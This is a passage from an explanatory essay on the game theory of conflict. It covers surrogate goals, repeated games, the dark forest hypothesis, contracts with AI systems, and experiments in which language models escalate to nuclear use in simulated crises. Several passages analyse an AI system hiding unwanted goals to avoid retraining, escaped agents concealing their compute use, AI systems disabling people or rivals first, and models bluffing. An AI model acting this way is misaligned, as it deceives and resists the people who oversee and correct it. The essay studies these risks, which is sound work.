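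Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives haven't changed. In both versions, a player should dare if it thinks the chance of the other daring is below one in six. Each player can therefore expect the new game to go as the old one would have, and is at least as well off whatever happens. The players don't have to agree on who would have won. By contrast, a player that expected to win would refuse a coin toss over who swerves, because the toss is worth only 3 to it and winning is worth 5.

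The example needs an unusual extra action, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such improvements exist in almost any game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed, if the players can also sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the result.

A surrogate goal applies the idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her running the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

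Alice has to believe that the agent will respond in the same way, so Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 invented scenarios to test whether language models could be made to do so. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which the model detects the substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and then answers the translation without seeing the original. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behavior. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, so they are better evidence about the methods than about what current systems can do.

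### Why an agent might turn down a safe improvement

An improvement that makes everyone better off if all adopt it can still be a bad idea to offer. Insurance makes some drivers careless, and an agent that knows a clash will be mild may likewise demand more. DiGiovanni and colleagues look for conditions under which each agent would nevertheless choose to take part. In their setting, agents submit programs that can read each other, and a program that is willing to renegotiate works as follows:

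1. Work out what the two sides' ordinary programs would do against each other.
2. If the result is wasteful, check whether both sides propose the same improvement.
3. If they do, carry it out. Otherwise, do what the ordinary program would have done.

In the scheduling example, both assistants would still insist on their owners' favorite slots, but when they saw that this led to no meeting, they would take the third slot and get 1 each.

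Offering to renegotiate is never a mistake if the agent is certain that the offer won't count against it. That is, if the two fail to reach an improvement, the opponent must respond just as it would have to the agent's ordinary program. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate.

The agents might still insist on different improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. To address this, DiGiovanni and colleagues have each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. An outcome is efficient if no change could help one side without hurting the other. If we also assume that nobody will punish an agent for adding certain outcomes to its set, each side is guaranteed at least its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. In the scheduling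 example, that payoff is 1, the same as each side would get by giving in completely. An agent can safely offer to fall back to this payoff because an opponent that makes extreme demands gains no more from the offer than from the agent's surrender.

The guarantee's value depends on the game. In the fairness example, the efficient outcomes run from (1, 1) to (2, 0), so X is guaranteed 1 and Y only 0. This is better for Y than war, but far from a fair share by any standard. The proofs also assume that the agents can read each other's programs perfectly and choose their own independently, which rules out committing early to influence the other agent.

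Two aims of the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda are to relax these assumptions and to find out what an agent must do to make others willing to take part. One candidate condition is that the agent demands the same as it would if the other side had declined. A stricter one is that it demands the same as it would if it had known in advance that the other side would decline. An agent that demands 60% whether or not its opponent takes part meets the first condition. It fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it expected a refusal, because the prospect of a milder clash has led it to demand more.

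The Center expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without prompting. It is more worried that people or early AI systems will rule them out by accident. It plans to test whether current models recommend hasty, irreversible commitments, to give AI companies low-effort ways to keep the option open, and to prepare for AI systems to take over some of the research. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that commits to its demands first will have set them before it had any stake in the substitute threats.

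Sensible safety rules could also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. If developers forbid a system to change its values without human approval, it could never adopt such a goal after a war between AI systems killed the people who could approve the change. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no one can be consulted. Developers would have to weigh that against the risk of a system misusing the exception, a risk the Center considers minimal.

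## Enforcement, repeated dealings, hiding and third parties

Liu's hunters and the agents in a commitment race meet once, with no authority above them and nobody else involved. Many real opponents expect to deal with each other again, are subject to the same courts, or have neighbours who will react to what they do. Some never find each other. These circumstances change how much a party would gain by attacking, even if its weapons and suspicions stay the same.

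### When the next meeting keeps the peace

Suppose two parties each get 3 from mutual restraint and 1 from mutual conflict. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. In a single meeting this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. If they expect to keep meeting, each can hold back until the other attacks, then attack in every later round. A party that breaks the peace then gains 2 in that round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3).

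The discount factor δ is the weight a party puts on a payoff one round from now, compared with the same payoff today. The later losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the gain of 2 when δ is 0.5 or more. In general, if g is the payoff from a successful betrayal, w from mutual restraint and p from mutual conflict, restraint can hold when

δ ≥ (g − w)/(g − p)

Repeated dealings make peace possible but don't guarantee it, because constant conflict is also stable. A party that expects an attack in every round does best to attack.

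changkun uses this condition to show what the speed of light does to cooperation. A party that discounts the future at 3% a year gives a payoff 23 years away half the weight of one today. Restraint can therefore hold only if a signal makes the round trip in about 23 years or less, which means that the two civilizations are within about 12 light years of each other. If they are 200 light years apart, the round trip takes 400 years, and an attacker gives the punishment less than a hundred-thousandth of its full weight. Only a civilization that discounted the future at less than 0.17% a year would care enough about it.

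On Earth, punishment for a betrayal can follow within weeks between governments, or milliseconds between AI agents, so the discount factor (δ) depends mostly on whether the relationship will last. A δ of 0.5 can also mean an even chance that the two parties will still be dealing with each other when the punishment is due. If an agent is hired for an afternoon and its trading partners check their accounts once a month, it may be gone before they notice a betrayal. An agent that can return under a new name also has little to fear from punishment, and an AI system that expects its developer to replace it next week may have no future dealings to lose.

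Repetition also fails if the victim doesn't survive to punish anyone. Suppose that an attack destroys the victim with probability s, and that the attacker then gets v in every later round. With the payoffs above, restraint requires a discount factor of at least 2/(4 − s(v − 1)):

| Attacker's payoff per round once the victim is gone (v) | Attack never destroys the victim | 50% chance | 90% chance |
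|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.50 | No δ is enough | No δ is enough |

If the winner can take everything, even a 50% chance of destroying the other side rules out peace, however patient the parties are. Moderate patience is enough to keep the peace, even when attacks nearly always work, if the winner would be worse off alone than it was in peace. Repeated dealings therefore protect a party only if it is hard to destroy or worth more to the other side alive than dead. Nuclear powers are hard to destroy, so they can treat their competition over AI as a long series of rounds. An AI system that its developers can delete is in a much weaker position, and its safety depends more on what they would lose without it.

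### Hobbes's sovereign

Hobbes thought that people escape the war of all against all by giving one ruler the power to punish whoever breaks an agreement, because "Covenants, without the Sword, are but words". In *Escaping the State of Nature*, Long (2019) tested this remedy on simple learning programs that could vote to set up a sovereign, which then changed the rewards for each action. They learned to cooperate much better than programs without these institutions. But the sovereign in such a game always does its job, while in practice it is hard to find somebody strong enough to punish and willing to do it fairly.

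Punishment can deter a first strike without being certain. In changkun's strike model, suppose strikes succeed 70% of the time and an enforcer has some added chance of destroying whoever strikes first. If a party is sure its opponent will attack, that chance must be at least 49% to make waiting the better choice. If the party thinks an attack is only 50% likely, 14% is enough. An unreliable enforcer can therefore keep the peace among moderately frightened parties, though not among those that feel certain of war. If strikes succeed 95% of the time, the required chances rise to 90% and 43%.

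Governments competing over AI have no such enforcer above them. AI agents that work for companies in the same country do have one, because their owners can sue each other, and a cloud provider or a bank can cut off an agent that misbehaves. Hobbes's remedy is mostly in place for these agents, as long as somebody can trace an attack to its source and the authorities remain stronger than the agents. It does not cover an agent that has escaped its owner and pays for its own hardware.

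### Contracts with AI systems

In a conflict between people and an AI system, current law protects only the people. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) considers systems of roughly human-level power whose goals differ from ours. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with a system whose goals overlap by 80%, and the police and courts will help the company if the system resists. The system can foresee this, so it has a reason to disable people first. The company gets the whole benefit of shutting the system down, but everyone bears the risk that the system fights back.

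Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above, multiplied by a thousand. Each side wants its attack to permanently disable the other and prevent a counterattack, so the threat of punishment in later rounds can't keep the peace.

Some obvious legal remedies don't work. Threatening misbehaving systems with deletion adds little, because they expect deletion anyway. A legal right not to be shut down would make peace more attractive to the systems, but any gain for them would come at people's expense, so they would expect people to withdraw the right as soon as it became inconvenient. A contract not to attack each other would also fail, because if one side broke it and won, the other would no longer be able to sue.

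Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. An AI system might sell a cure for a disease in return for computing power to pursue its own goals. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce. If a buyer values some goods at 6, the seller values them at 1 and the price is 3, both gain from the sale, but each would gain more by taking what the other hands over and giving nothing back. A court removes this incentive by making the cheat pay compensation.

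The contracts reduce the risk of war by making each side more valuable to the other alive. Suppose an attack is sure to succeed, and the winner gets 5 in that round and 3 in every later round. If peace is also worth 3 a round, no amount of patience prevents the attack. If trade raises the value of peace to 4, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to prevent it.

The size of the gains from trade is much less certain. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to sell when AI systems are better at every task, because a system gains by leaving people the work at which their disadvantage is smallest. The economics is sound, but the gain may be small compared with the land and energy that people use. The proposal also does nothing about a system so powerful that it needs nothing from people, a case Salib and Goldstein exclude from their analysis. Owning property would also let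 a hostile system save up for an attack.

They also expect trade to remove the danger of preventive war. In the earlier bargaining model, trade would have to be very valuable to do this. If people's chance of winning a war is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.1 and the stakes last for many years, war remains the better choice for them unless trade is worth about 0.3 of the yearly prize to each side. Smaller gains could still prevent a war when power shifts more slowly.

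So far, AI companies have made promises to their models rather than signing contracts with them. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models. It has also said that it will interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, though it has not promised to act on those preferences. A model cannot sue the company for breaking these commitments. A developer could make such promises more credible by signing a contract that lets a charity or other third party sue if the developer breaks them, but the model would still have to believe that the contract existed.

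### Why hiding needs weaker premises than attacking

Liu's hunters do two things: they stay silent, and they shoot whatever they find. changkun found that silence follows from much weaker assumptions. Let λ_R be the chance that others detect a civilization if it reveals itself, and λ_H the chance if it hides. Let ρ_D be its risk of destruction once others have detected it, and ρ₀ its risk before that. B is what it gains from open contact, C is what hiding costs it, and M is again its loss from dying. Hiding is the better choice when

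(λ_R − λ_H)(ρ_D − ρ₀)M > B + C

Suppose that broadcasting raises a civilization's chance of being detected only from 1% to 2%, that one civilization in ten is hostile, that strikes succeed 70% of the time, and that an undetected civilization is safe. Detection then carries a 7% risk of extinction even if every peaceful civilization refrains from striking, so broadcasting adds 0.07 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If extinction means a loss of a million units, broadcasting is worthwhile only if it brings in at least 700 units, including what it saves on hiding. If the loss is ten million units, broadcasting has to bring in 7,000.

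The case for hiding therefore strengthens without limit as M grows, but the case for attacking does not, because the strike threshold here stays near 0.3 however large the loss. The contrast is even greater when weapons are poor. If strikes succeed only 20% of the time, the strike threshold is 0.8, but a party should still give up 200 units to stay hidden. The case for hiding requires only that some parties are hostile and that there is a real chance of escaping their notice.

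changkun's two simulations support this difference. Each setting had twelve runs of 3,000 steps. In the first simulation, a hundred civilizations inherit two habits from survivors, whether to broadcast and whether to strike what they find, and civilizations with more peaceful contacts leave more offspring. News and weapons travel at the speed of light. With 10% of civilizations hostile and a strike success of 70%, the share that broadcast fell from 70% to 5% or less in every run, while the habit of striking also nearly died out. Striking survived only when 30% of civilizations were hostile, strikes succeeded 95% of the time and nobody else could see them. It then spread to between 15% and 85% of the non-hostile civilizations in eleven of the twelve runs. Without any hostile civilizations, and with enough to gain from contact, most kept broadcasting.

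In the second simulation, civilizations grow, watch what happens to others and apply the formulas for hiding and striking. They start out believing that almost nobody strikes. Typically, only 10% of those that had lived for 100 steps still broadcast. The ones in hiding had seen attacks and estimated that a detected civilization had about a 13% chance of being destroyed, while the broadcasters kept their starting estimate of 0.5%. When changkun stopped civilizations from learning, all of them broadcast, and the share of discoveries that ended in a first strike by a non-hostile civilization fell from 36% to 14%. It also fell to 14% when each strike had a 60% chance of exposing the attacker to everyone else.

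changkun chose the settings, so the simulations are no evidence about how common such behaviour is anywhere. But silence appeared in both of them whenever civilizations had something to fear and could learn or evolve, while striking depended heavily on who was stronger and who was watching.

### Is the forest dark?

The formula also implies that hiding achieves nothing if others can find a quiet civilization as easily as a loud one, so that λ_R equals λ_H. Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, argues that this is closer to the truth, because space is mostly transparent and a civilization with large enough telescopes could find others by their big structures and machines without waiting for a radio message. Advanced civilizations could then check every star and destroy whatever they found, which makes humanity's survival hard to explain. Smith also questions who would destroy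 the others if all advanced civilizations were hiding.

The last objection is weaker than the others, because a few hostile civilizations that attack from hiding could be enough. Smith accepts that fear of one genocidal civilization could make all the others hide, but he rejects Liu's further claim that every rational civilization should become genocidal. That claim is also where changkun's argument needs its strongest assumptions.

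On Earth, how hard it is to hide something depends on what it is. A government can't conceal a giant data centre for long, but Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates suggest it may be able to conceal many small ones. Splitting a large project across small data centres makes it slower and more expensive, which raises C. Companies also want customers and investors, which raises B, so they usually advertise their AI systems. Training runs and better algorithms are easier to hide than buildings. Rivals therefore know of each other's existence but often not of each other's progress, which resembles an ordinary arms race more than a dark forest.

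An AI system that runs on its developers' machines can't hide from them, but it may be able to hide its aims. It only has to behave normally, so C is close to zero. If admitting to an unwanted goal leads to retraining, and the system cares about keeping the goal, silence is the better choice under the formula. Developers can change that by rewarding systems that disclose such goals or by making the consequences milder.

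Software agents that have escaped their owners are the best candidates for Liu's hidden hunters. A small program can hide among billions of others. But an agent that needs a lot of computing power has to get it from somebody, and its use leaves traces in bills, logs and heat. Staying hidden therefore limits what an agent can do, at least until powerful models need much less hardware.

### Witnesses

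A hunter who shoots makes a noise. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, applied lessons from nuclear deterrence to a civilization that considers destroying another merely because it might become a threat. To escape punishment, the attacker has to identify everything that matters, hit it, destroy the victim's ability to retaliate for good, and be right that no other civilization will respond. Korhonen multiplies the four probabilities:

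| Attacker's confidence in each condition | Chance that somebody strikes back |
|---|---|
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 18.5% |
| 99.75% | 1% |

Korhonen suggests that a threat to destroy between 1% and 10% of what a civilization has may be enough to deter it. If retaliation would be total, an attacker may need more than 99% confidence in every condition before an attack looks safe. These figures are suppositions, and multiplying the probabilities of the conditions assumes that the conditions are independent, though good intelligence might improve the attacker's confidence in all of them together.

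Survivors are a problem for the attacker too. Korhonen says that five thousand people could grow back to seven billion in little more than 700 years at 1% growth a year. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, but even that is short for a civilization that attacked to secure its distant future. The most dangerous witnesses may be the attacker's own colonies, which might fear that a civilization willing to exterminate strangers would do the same to them. A target that seems weak might also be bait that a stronger civilization set out to find out who attacks.

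Chao Yu drew a similar lesson in "The Dark Forest Rule" (2015), which Dam quotes. Yu argues that a hunter who shoots a child may bring other hunters after him, so he does better to stay hidden and leave the child alone. Yu thus uses Liu's argument for silence as a reason not to attack.

Two papers that share an author also differ on whether third parties make war less likely. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, treated first contact as a two-player game like the Cold War, but without any way to communicate. Attacking is risk-dominant in their game, though they warned that it might be premature to conclude that humanity should strike first. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, replied that if we found a civilization nearby, there would probably be many more that we had not seen, and something must be stopping them from attacking each other and us. If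 both civilizations reason this way, neither has much cause to expect an attack.

The strength of this argument depends on how the neighbour survived. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that civilizations destroy whatever they see and a 50% chance that something restrains them. A civilization that has long been visible might have a 5% chance of surviving in the first case and a 50% chance in the second. Finding it alive then raises the probability of restraint from 50% to 91%. But finding a neighbour that had been hiding until then would be almost no evidence of restraint, because it could have survived either way. Similarly, if many AI agents have operated openly on a network for a long time, they probably aren't destroying each other on sight.

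Witnesses can also become allies. In changkun's model, each ally that might avenge the victim makes an attack less attractive. If strikes succeed 70% of the time and each of five allies independently has a 20% chance of destroying the attacker, waiting is safer than striking, even for a party that is certain it will be attacked.

### Nobody knows who else is there

Allies and witnesses can deter an attack only if the attacker takes them into account. Dam examines an open roster, where no party can know that its list of the others is complete. An agent that wants to survive as long as possible has located a second agent and can strike it, collaborate with it or leave it alone. An unseen party may attack the first agent, help it or strike the second, and its reaction may depend on what the first agent did.

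In Dam's main example, an agent has located a known aggressor that will attack in every later step. The aggressor's attacks succeed 99% of the time, and the agent's strikes succeed 90% of the time. Apart from any attack, the agent has a 90% chance of surviving each step. With two later steps, the agent can expect to survive for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking is clearly better if nobody else is involved.

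Dam then works out how likely it can be that an unseen party will act before this answer stops being safe. Below the threshold, striking is better whatever else the agent believes. Above it, some possible belief about the unseen parties makes another choice better:

| Later steps | Threshold if unseen parties may attack or help | Threshold if they never help the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
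| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold falls to 0.039 entirely because an unseen protector might help the agent. Over 200 steps, striking the aggressor adds only about seven steps to the agent's expected life, because even an agent that nobody attacks has a 10% chance of dying in each step. A protector that rewarded restraint could keep the agent alive for nearly all 200 steps. Without such protectors, the threshold barely changes with the horizon.

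These thresholds describe the worst case. An agent that puts the chance of outside action at 10% over 200 steps is not wrong to strike, but it can't justify striking by looking only at the aggressor. It also has to account for what the unseen parties would do. So does an agent that prefers to hold back, which means Dam's result doesn't support peace in general. The result counts against arguments that leave out third parties, as ten of the sixteen treatments Dam examined do.

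An unseen party can also help an agent without meaning to. In one of Dam's examples, a strong attacker is about to attack the agent. If the agent strikes, it reveals itself to a much weaker attacker, which attacks it at once. The weak attack usually fails, but it makes the strong attacker slightly less likely to find the agent still there, which is enough to make it go elsewhere. The agent survives for an expected 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

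The two-party answer is more likely to hold when unseen parties are too far away to respond quickly. With six later steps, the threshold is 0.398 if an unseen party could respond in the next step, but 0.768 if no response could arrive before the fifth. AI agents on an open network are in a worse position than governments, because they face many strangers who can react almost at once. Governments know which other governments exist, and there are few parties they may have missed, such as a secret project or an escaped AI system. But they can't be sure how the parties they know about would react to an attack on a data centre.

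### Dark forests of AI systems

Two writers have applied Liu's idea to AI systems and reached opposite conclusions. The investor Albert Wenger, in *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (Continuations, 2025), argues that many superintelligent systems would be safer than one. A system that tried to dominate the world would expect the others to attack it, much as nuclear powers deter each other. Each would therefore "stay dark", which for Wenger means never gathering enough resources to attract attention. He finds this somewhat reassuring, although he recognizes that the systems might gang up on humanity.

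The argument for staying hidden is sound within its limits, since it needs only weak premises. But it does not fit well with the comparison to nuclear deterrence, which works because each side knows that the other has weapons. Hidden systems can deter an attacker only if it worries about witnesses it has not found. People would also have little idea how many hidden systems there were or what they wanted. And fear would limit the systems' resources only until one of them thought it could defeat the rest.

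"The Silent War", a 2025 essay by A. Nobody on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI systems will attack one another. An AI with broadly human abilities or better would secretly map a rival's hardware and backups, then destroy them all at once. People would see only an unexplained technical failure. Other systems might prefer to cooperate, but a single one built to hunt its rivals would force all of them to strike first. The winner would then turn on humanity, because people could build new rivals.

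The claim that one hunter is enough repeats the mistake in the uncorrected chain of suspicion. As in the earlier example of near copies, if one system in a hundred is a hunter, fear of hunters alone justifies a strike only if strikes succeed more than 99% of the time. That threshold falls to about half if the systems have found each other and are unsure how well strikes work. A. Nobody reaches the conclusion more directly, by assuming that an attacker waits until success is certain.

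Readers objected that an attacker can't make sure it has found every backup without risking detection. It would have to break into the systems that hold them, and each break-in may give it away. Destroying offline copies takes physical attacks that people would notice. A weaker system might also attack early rather than wait for the perfect moment, just to disrupt a stronger rival's preparations. One reader added that, by the same logic, the United States should have bombed the Soviet Union in the 1950s.

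A. Nobody replied that a system could use people or machines that couldn't be traced back to it, and that a nuclear war ruins even its winner, whereas a war between AI systems would do the winner almost no harm. But third parties could still harm the winner. People own the data centres, and they have every reason to investigate when one fails and to shut down whatever they think was responsible. Other AI systems may notice an attack that people miss. To escape detection, the attacker would have to deceive all of them, including any it didn't know about.

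A. Nobody's one test of the theory is whether advanced AI projects start to fail irreversibly for no apparent reason. A cluster of such failures would be worth investigating, but bugs, faulty hardware and human attackers are more familiar explanations. An absence of failures would count against the theory only weakly, since it could also mean that no system was yet capable of such an attack.

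## What experiments with people and AI agents show

Nobody has yet seen AI systems go to war with each other, and simulations like Kuusela and Roy's can only show what follows from the rules their designers wrote. In an experiment, the players choose for themselves. Economists have had students play games that model arms races, and more recently researchers have placed language models in simulated nuclear crises and simple games where they choose whether to attack. Both people and models often attack when peace would be better for both sides, but the rate depends so heavily on the rules of the game that no single figure is very informative.

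### Students in an arms race

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, designed a game in which attacking is never profitable. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first twelve, a player won between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 in a lottery and could spend AU$1 on a "rocket". In any round, a player could also spend AU$1.50 on a strike. If the striker had more rockets, the other player lost all earlier lottery winnings, 90% of later ones and the ability to strike. If both had the same number, both suffered these losses. If the striker had fewer, only the striker did.

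Players who cared only about money, and knew that about each other, would never arm or strike. Real students did both:

| Version of the game | Pairs | Ended in a strike | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 29 | 45% | AU$7.22 |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 29 | 10% | AU$7.60 |
| One side starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | AU$2.43 |
| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 26 | 27% | AU$3.27 |

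In the first version, both players in 12 pairs bought a rocket every round, wasting AU$12 each, and stayed at peace. In the other 17 pairs, one player pulled ahead, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, usually as soon as the lead appeared. A strike by the player with more rockets was certain to succeed, so the strike threshold was the cost of a strike divided by what that player stood to lose, or roughly 4% to 8%. A leading player who saw a 10% chance of being overtaken and struck later therefore had enough reason to strike immediately.

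Fear was probably the main motive, but not the only one. Among students who bought rockets in the first two versions, 82% said they wanted protection, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to strike. But a strike cost less than two more rockets, so some strikers may just have wanted to stop paying for the race. Three of them struck in the last round, when they no longer had anything to fear.

Hiding the rockets almost eliminated strikes but did not end the arms race. In 16 pairs one player was ahead without knowing it, and none of these players struck, because striking would have been suicidal if they had been behind. A hidden arsenal deterred attack much as a possible second strike would. This complicates the case for openness, because revealing a government's intentions may reassure a rival, but revealing its strength may show the rival when an attack is safe. Inspectors in a data centre could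 learn about both.

A permanent imbalance was the most dangerous version of the experiment, and nine of the 30 stronger players struck in the first round. But most of the pairs that stayed at peace had a gap of at least one and a half rockets, too wide for the weaker player to close in a single round. Any lead made a strike certain to succeed, so the size of the gap mattered mainly because a small lead could disappear. The players seem to have feared a future shift in power, as in the theory of preventive war, but this pattern is only suggestive because just nine pairs stayed at peace. By contrast, changkun's simulated civilizations mostly attacked those far below them.

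In the last version, the two players could also bargain over AU$7 in every round, and they nearly always split it equally. This trade gave each player at most AU$1.80 more than the lottery, yet the share of pairs with a strike fell from 70% to 27%. This partly supports Salib and Goldstein's idea that trade can keep the peace between people and AI systems, although players who could trade did not buy fewer rockets.

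In an earlier game without rockets, by Klaus Abbink and Thomas de Haan (2014), whoever struck first was safe from then on, and the victim lost almost everything they had in the game. As many as 80% of players struck, again for no profit. The losses in both experiments were small, and players in the rocket game couldn't talk to each other. Real leaders have advisers and far more reason to be careful, but they also have far more to fear, so it isn't clear whether they would strike more or less often than students.

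### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models run imaginary countries through a two-week crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons (described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed their opponent, predicted its next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more drastic one, and only that side learned of the change.

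At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a model at least threatened a strategic strike, the kind aimed at the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear move that the simulation's accidents escalated. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

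It is hard to tell whether the models attacked out of fear or for gain. In every game about a rising and a declining power, they argued for acting before the balance shifted, which is the logic of preventive war. But the rising side had been told that its opportunity might not come again, so the models were partly repeating their instructions. The simulation also declared a winner, which gave them a reason to attack even an opponent they didn't fear.

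Understanding the security dilemma didn't reliably prevent escalation. In one game, Claude recognized that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an imminent first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it described a dangerous spiral but still launched a large nuclear campaign, arguing that if it backed down, every rival would learn that pressure worked. Jervis partly blamed such spirals on leaders' ignorance of them, but Claude identified this one and gave more weight to its reputation, as a player in a game of chicken might.

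Threats seldom made the other side yield. After 268 actions at the nuclear level, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time. Restraint didn't work either, at least in games without a deadline. GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents treated escalation as safe. It had more nuclear weapons than they did but lost all of those games.

Models also bluffed. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle of the escalation scale, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced, and near the top, 60% did. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust. Claude gave up little by being honest when the stakes were low, so that honesty was poor evidence of what it would do when they were high.

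Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 more than anything else did:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Typical peak of escalation, on a scale up to 1,000 | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

In one game it held back for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign just before time ran out. It is unclear whether it had planned this. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. But the result makes sense, since a player that is about to lose permanently, like an AI system facing retirement, has no future dealings to protect.

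### The same models, asked one question at a time

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less escalation when they asked models for single decisions. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and actually using them in fewer than 2%.

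GPT-5.2 was in both studies, and in Payne's it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. Part of the difference comes from the number of turns. Payne's games averaged about sixteen, and a 2% chance per turn adds up to about 28% over a game that long. The rest presumably comes from facing an opponent that also escalates, having a game to win, and occasional accidents. So even if a model rarely gives dangerous advice on single questions, long crises can still often end in disaster.

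The models' answers depended less on wording than on which country they advised. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States, which may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine rather than prejudice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

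The most troubling result is that the answers were unstable. When nothing but the order of the options changed, a model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the questions, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that no one is giving a chatbot control of missile silos. But militaries already use such models for advice, and an official who asks only once may not realize that another run could have given the opposite answer.

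### Attacking a copy of oneself

For conflicts between AI agents, Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, offers a simpler test. In each round, agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, with the outcomes ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the first attack ended the game. Four models played 20 games in each of four versions:

| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
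| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81% |
| Two agents, told that there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents that can send messages, unknown number of rounds | 43% |

Part of the increase in wars with three agents is inevitable, because any one of them can start a war. But Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in the ordinary two-agent games, and 30% of its three-agent games ended in war, so adding another stranger seems to have changed its behavior too. When the agents knew the number of rounds, many reasoned that attacking is best in the last round, so there is no peace to protect in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

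Agents could read each other's messages only from the second round on, yet 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages broke out in the first round, as did almost all the wars in the version without them. The agents must therefore have become more peaceful before they had read any messages, perhaps because they expected to talk later or because the prompt mentioned communication. With messages, wars in which both agents attacked fell from 27 to 7, but wars with a single attacker went from 25 to 27.

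These games can't separate fear from greed, because an attack avoided the worst outcome and could also bring the best one. GPT-5 gave both reasons for attacking. Chupilkin classified the agents' written reasoning in the two-agent games without messages, and found precaution or preemption in 28% of entries and hopes of lasting cooperation in 51%. These percentages are weak evidence of how often fear caused a war, because the entries are only what the models wrote before acting, and peaceful games lasted longer and so produced more of them. Abbink and colleagues' rocket game isolates fear much better, because a strike there wins nothing.

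In Chupilkin's games, every agent played against another agent running on the same model. GPT-5's games ended in war 96% of the time across the four versions, and Sonnet's 33% of the time. The prompt described the opponent only as another agent, so a model had no particular reason to trust it. In 25 of the 80 ordinary two-agent games, one copy attacked while the other held back, although they had received practically the same prompt. An agent that relied on its copy to choose as it did would have been wrong in almost a third of those games. Knowing that an opponent is a copy is still evidence about its aims, but it is a less reliable guide to a single choice than people assume when they argue that an agent facing its copy is facing itself.

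*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes experiments in which models received a score for how similar the other agent was to them. High scores could lead models to cooperate in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, though models differed drastically in how they responded. The data behind the score made little or no difference. When models instead read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity for themselves, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own. An agent that judges almost every other agent to be like itself will cooperate easily, but this also makes it easy for an impostor to exploit.

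### Agents that help each other

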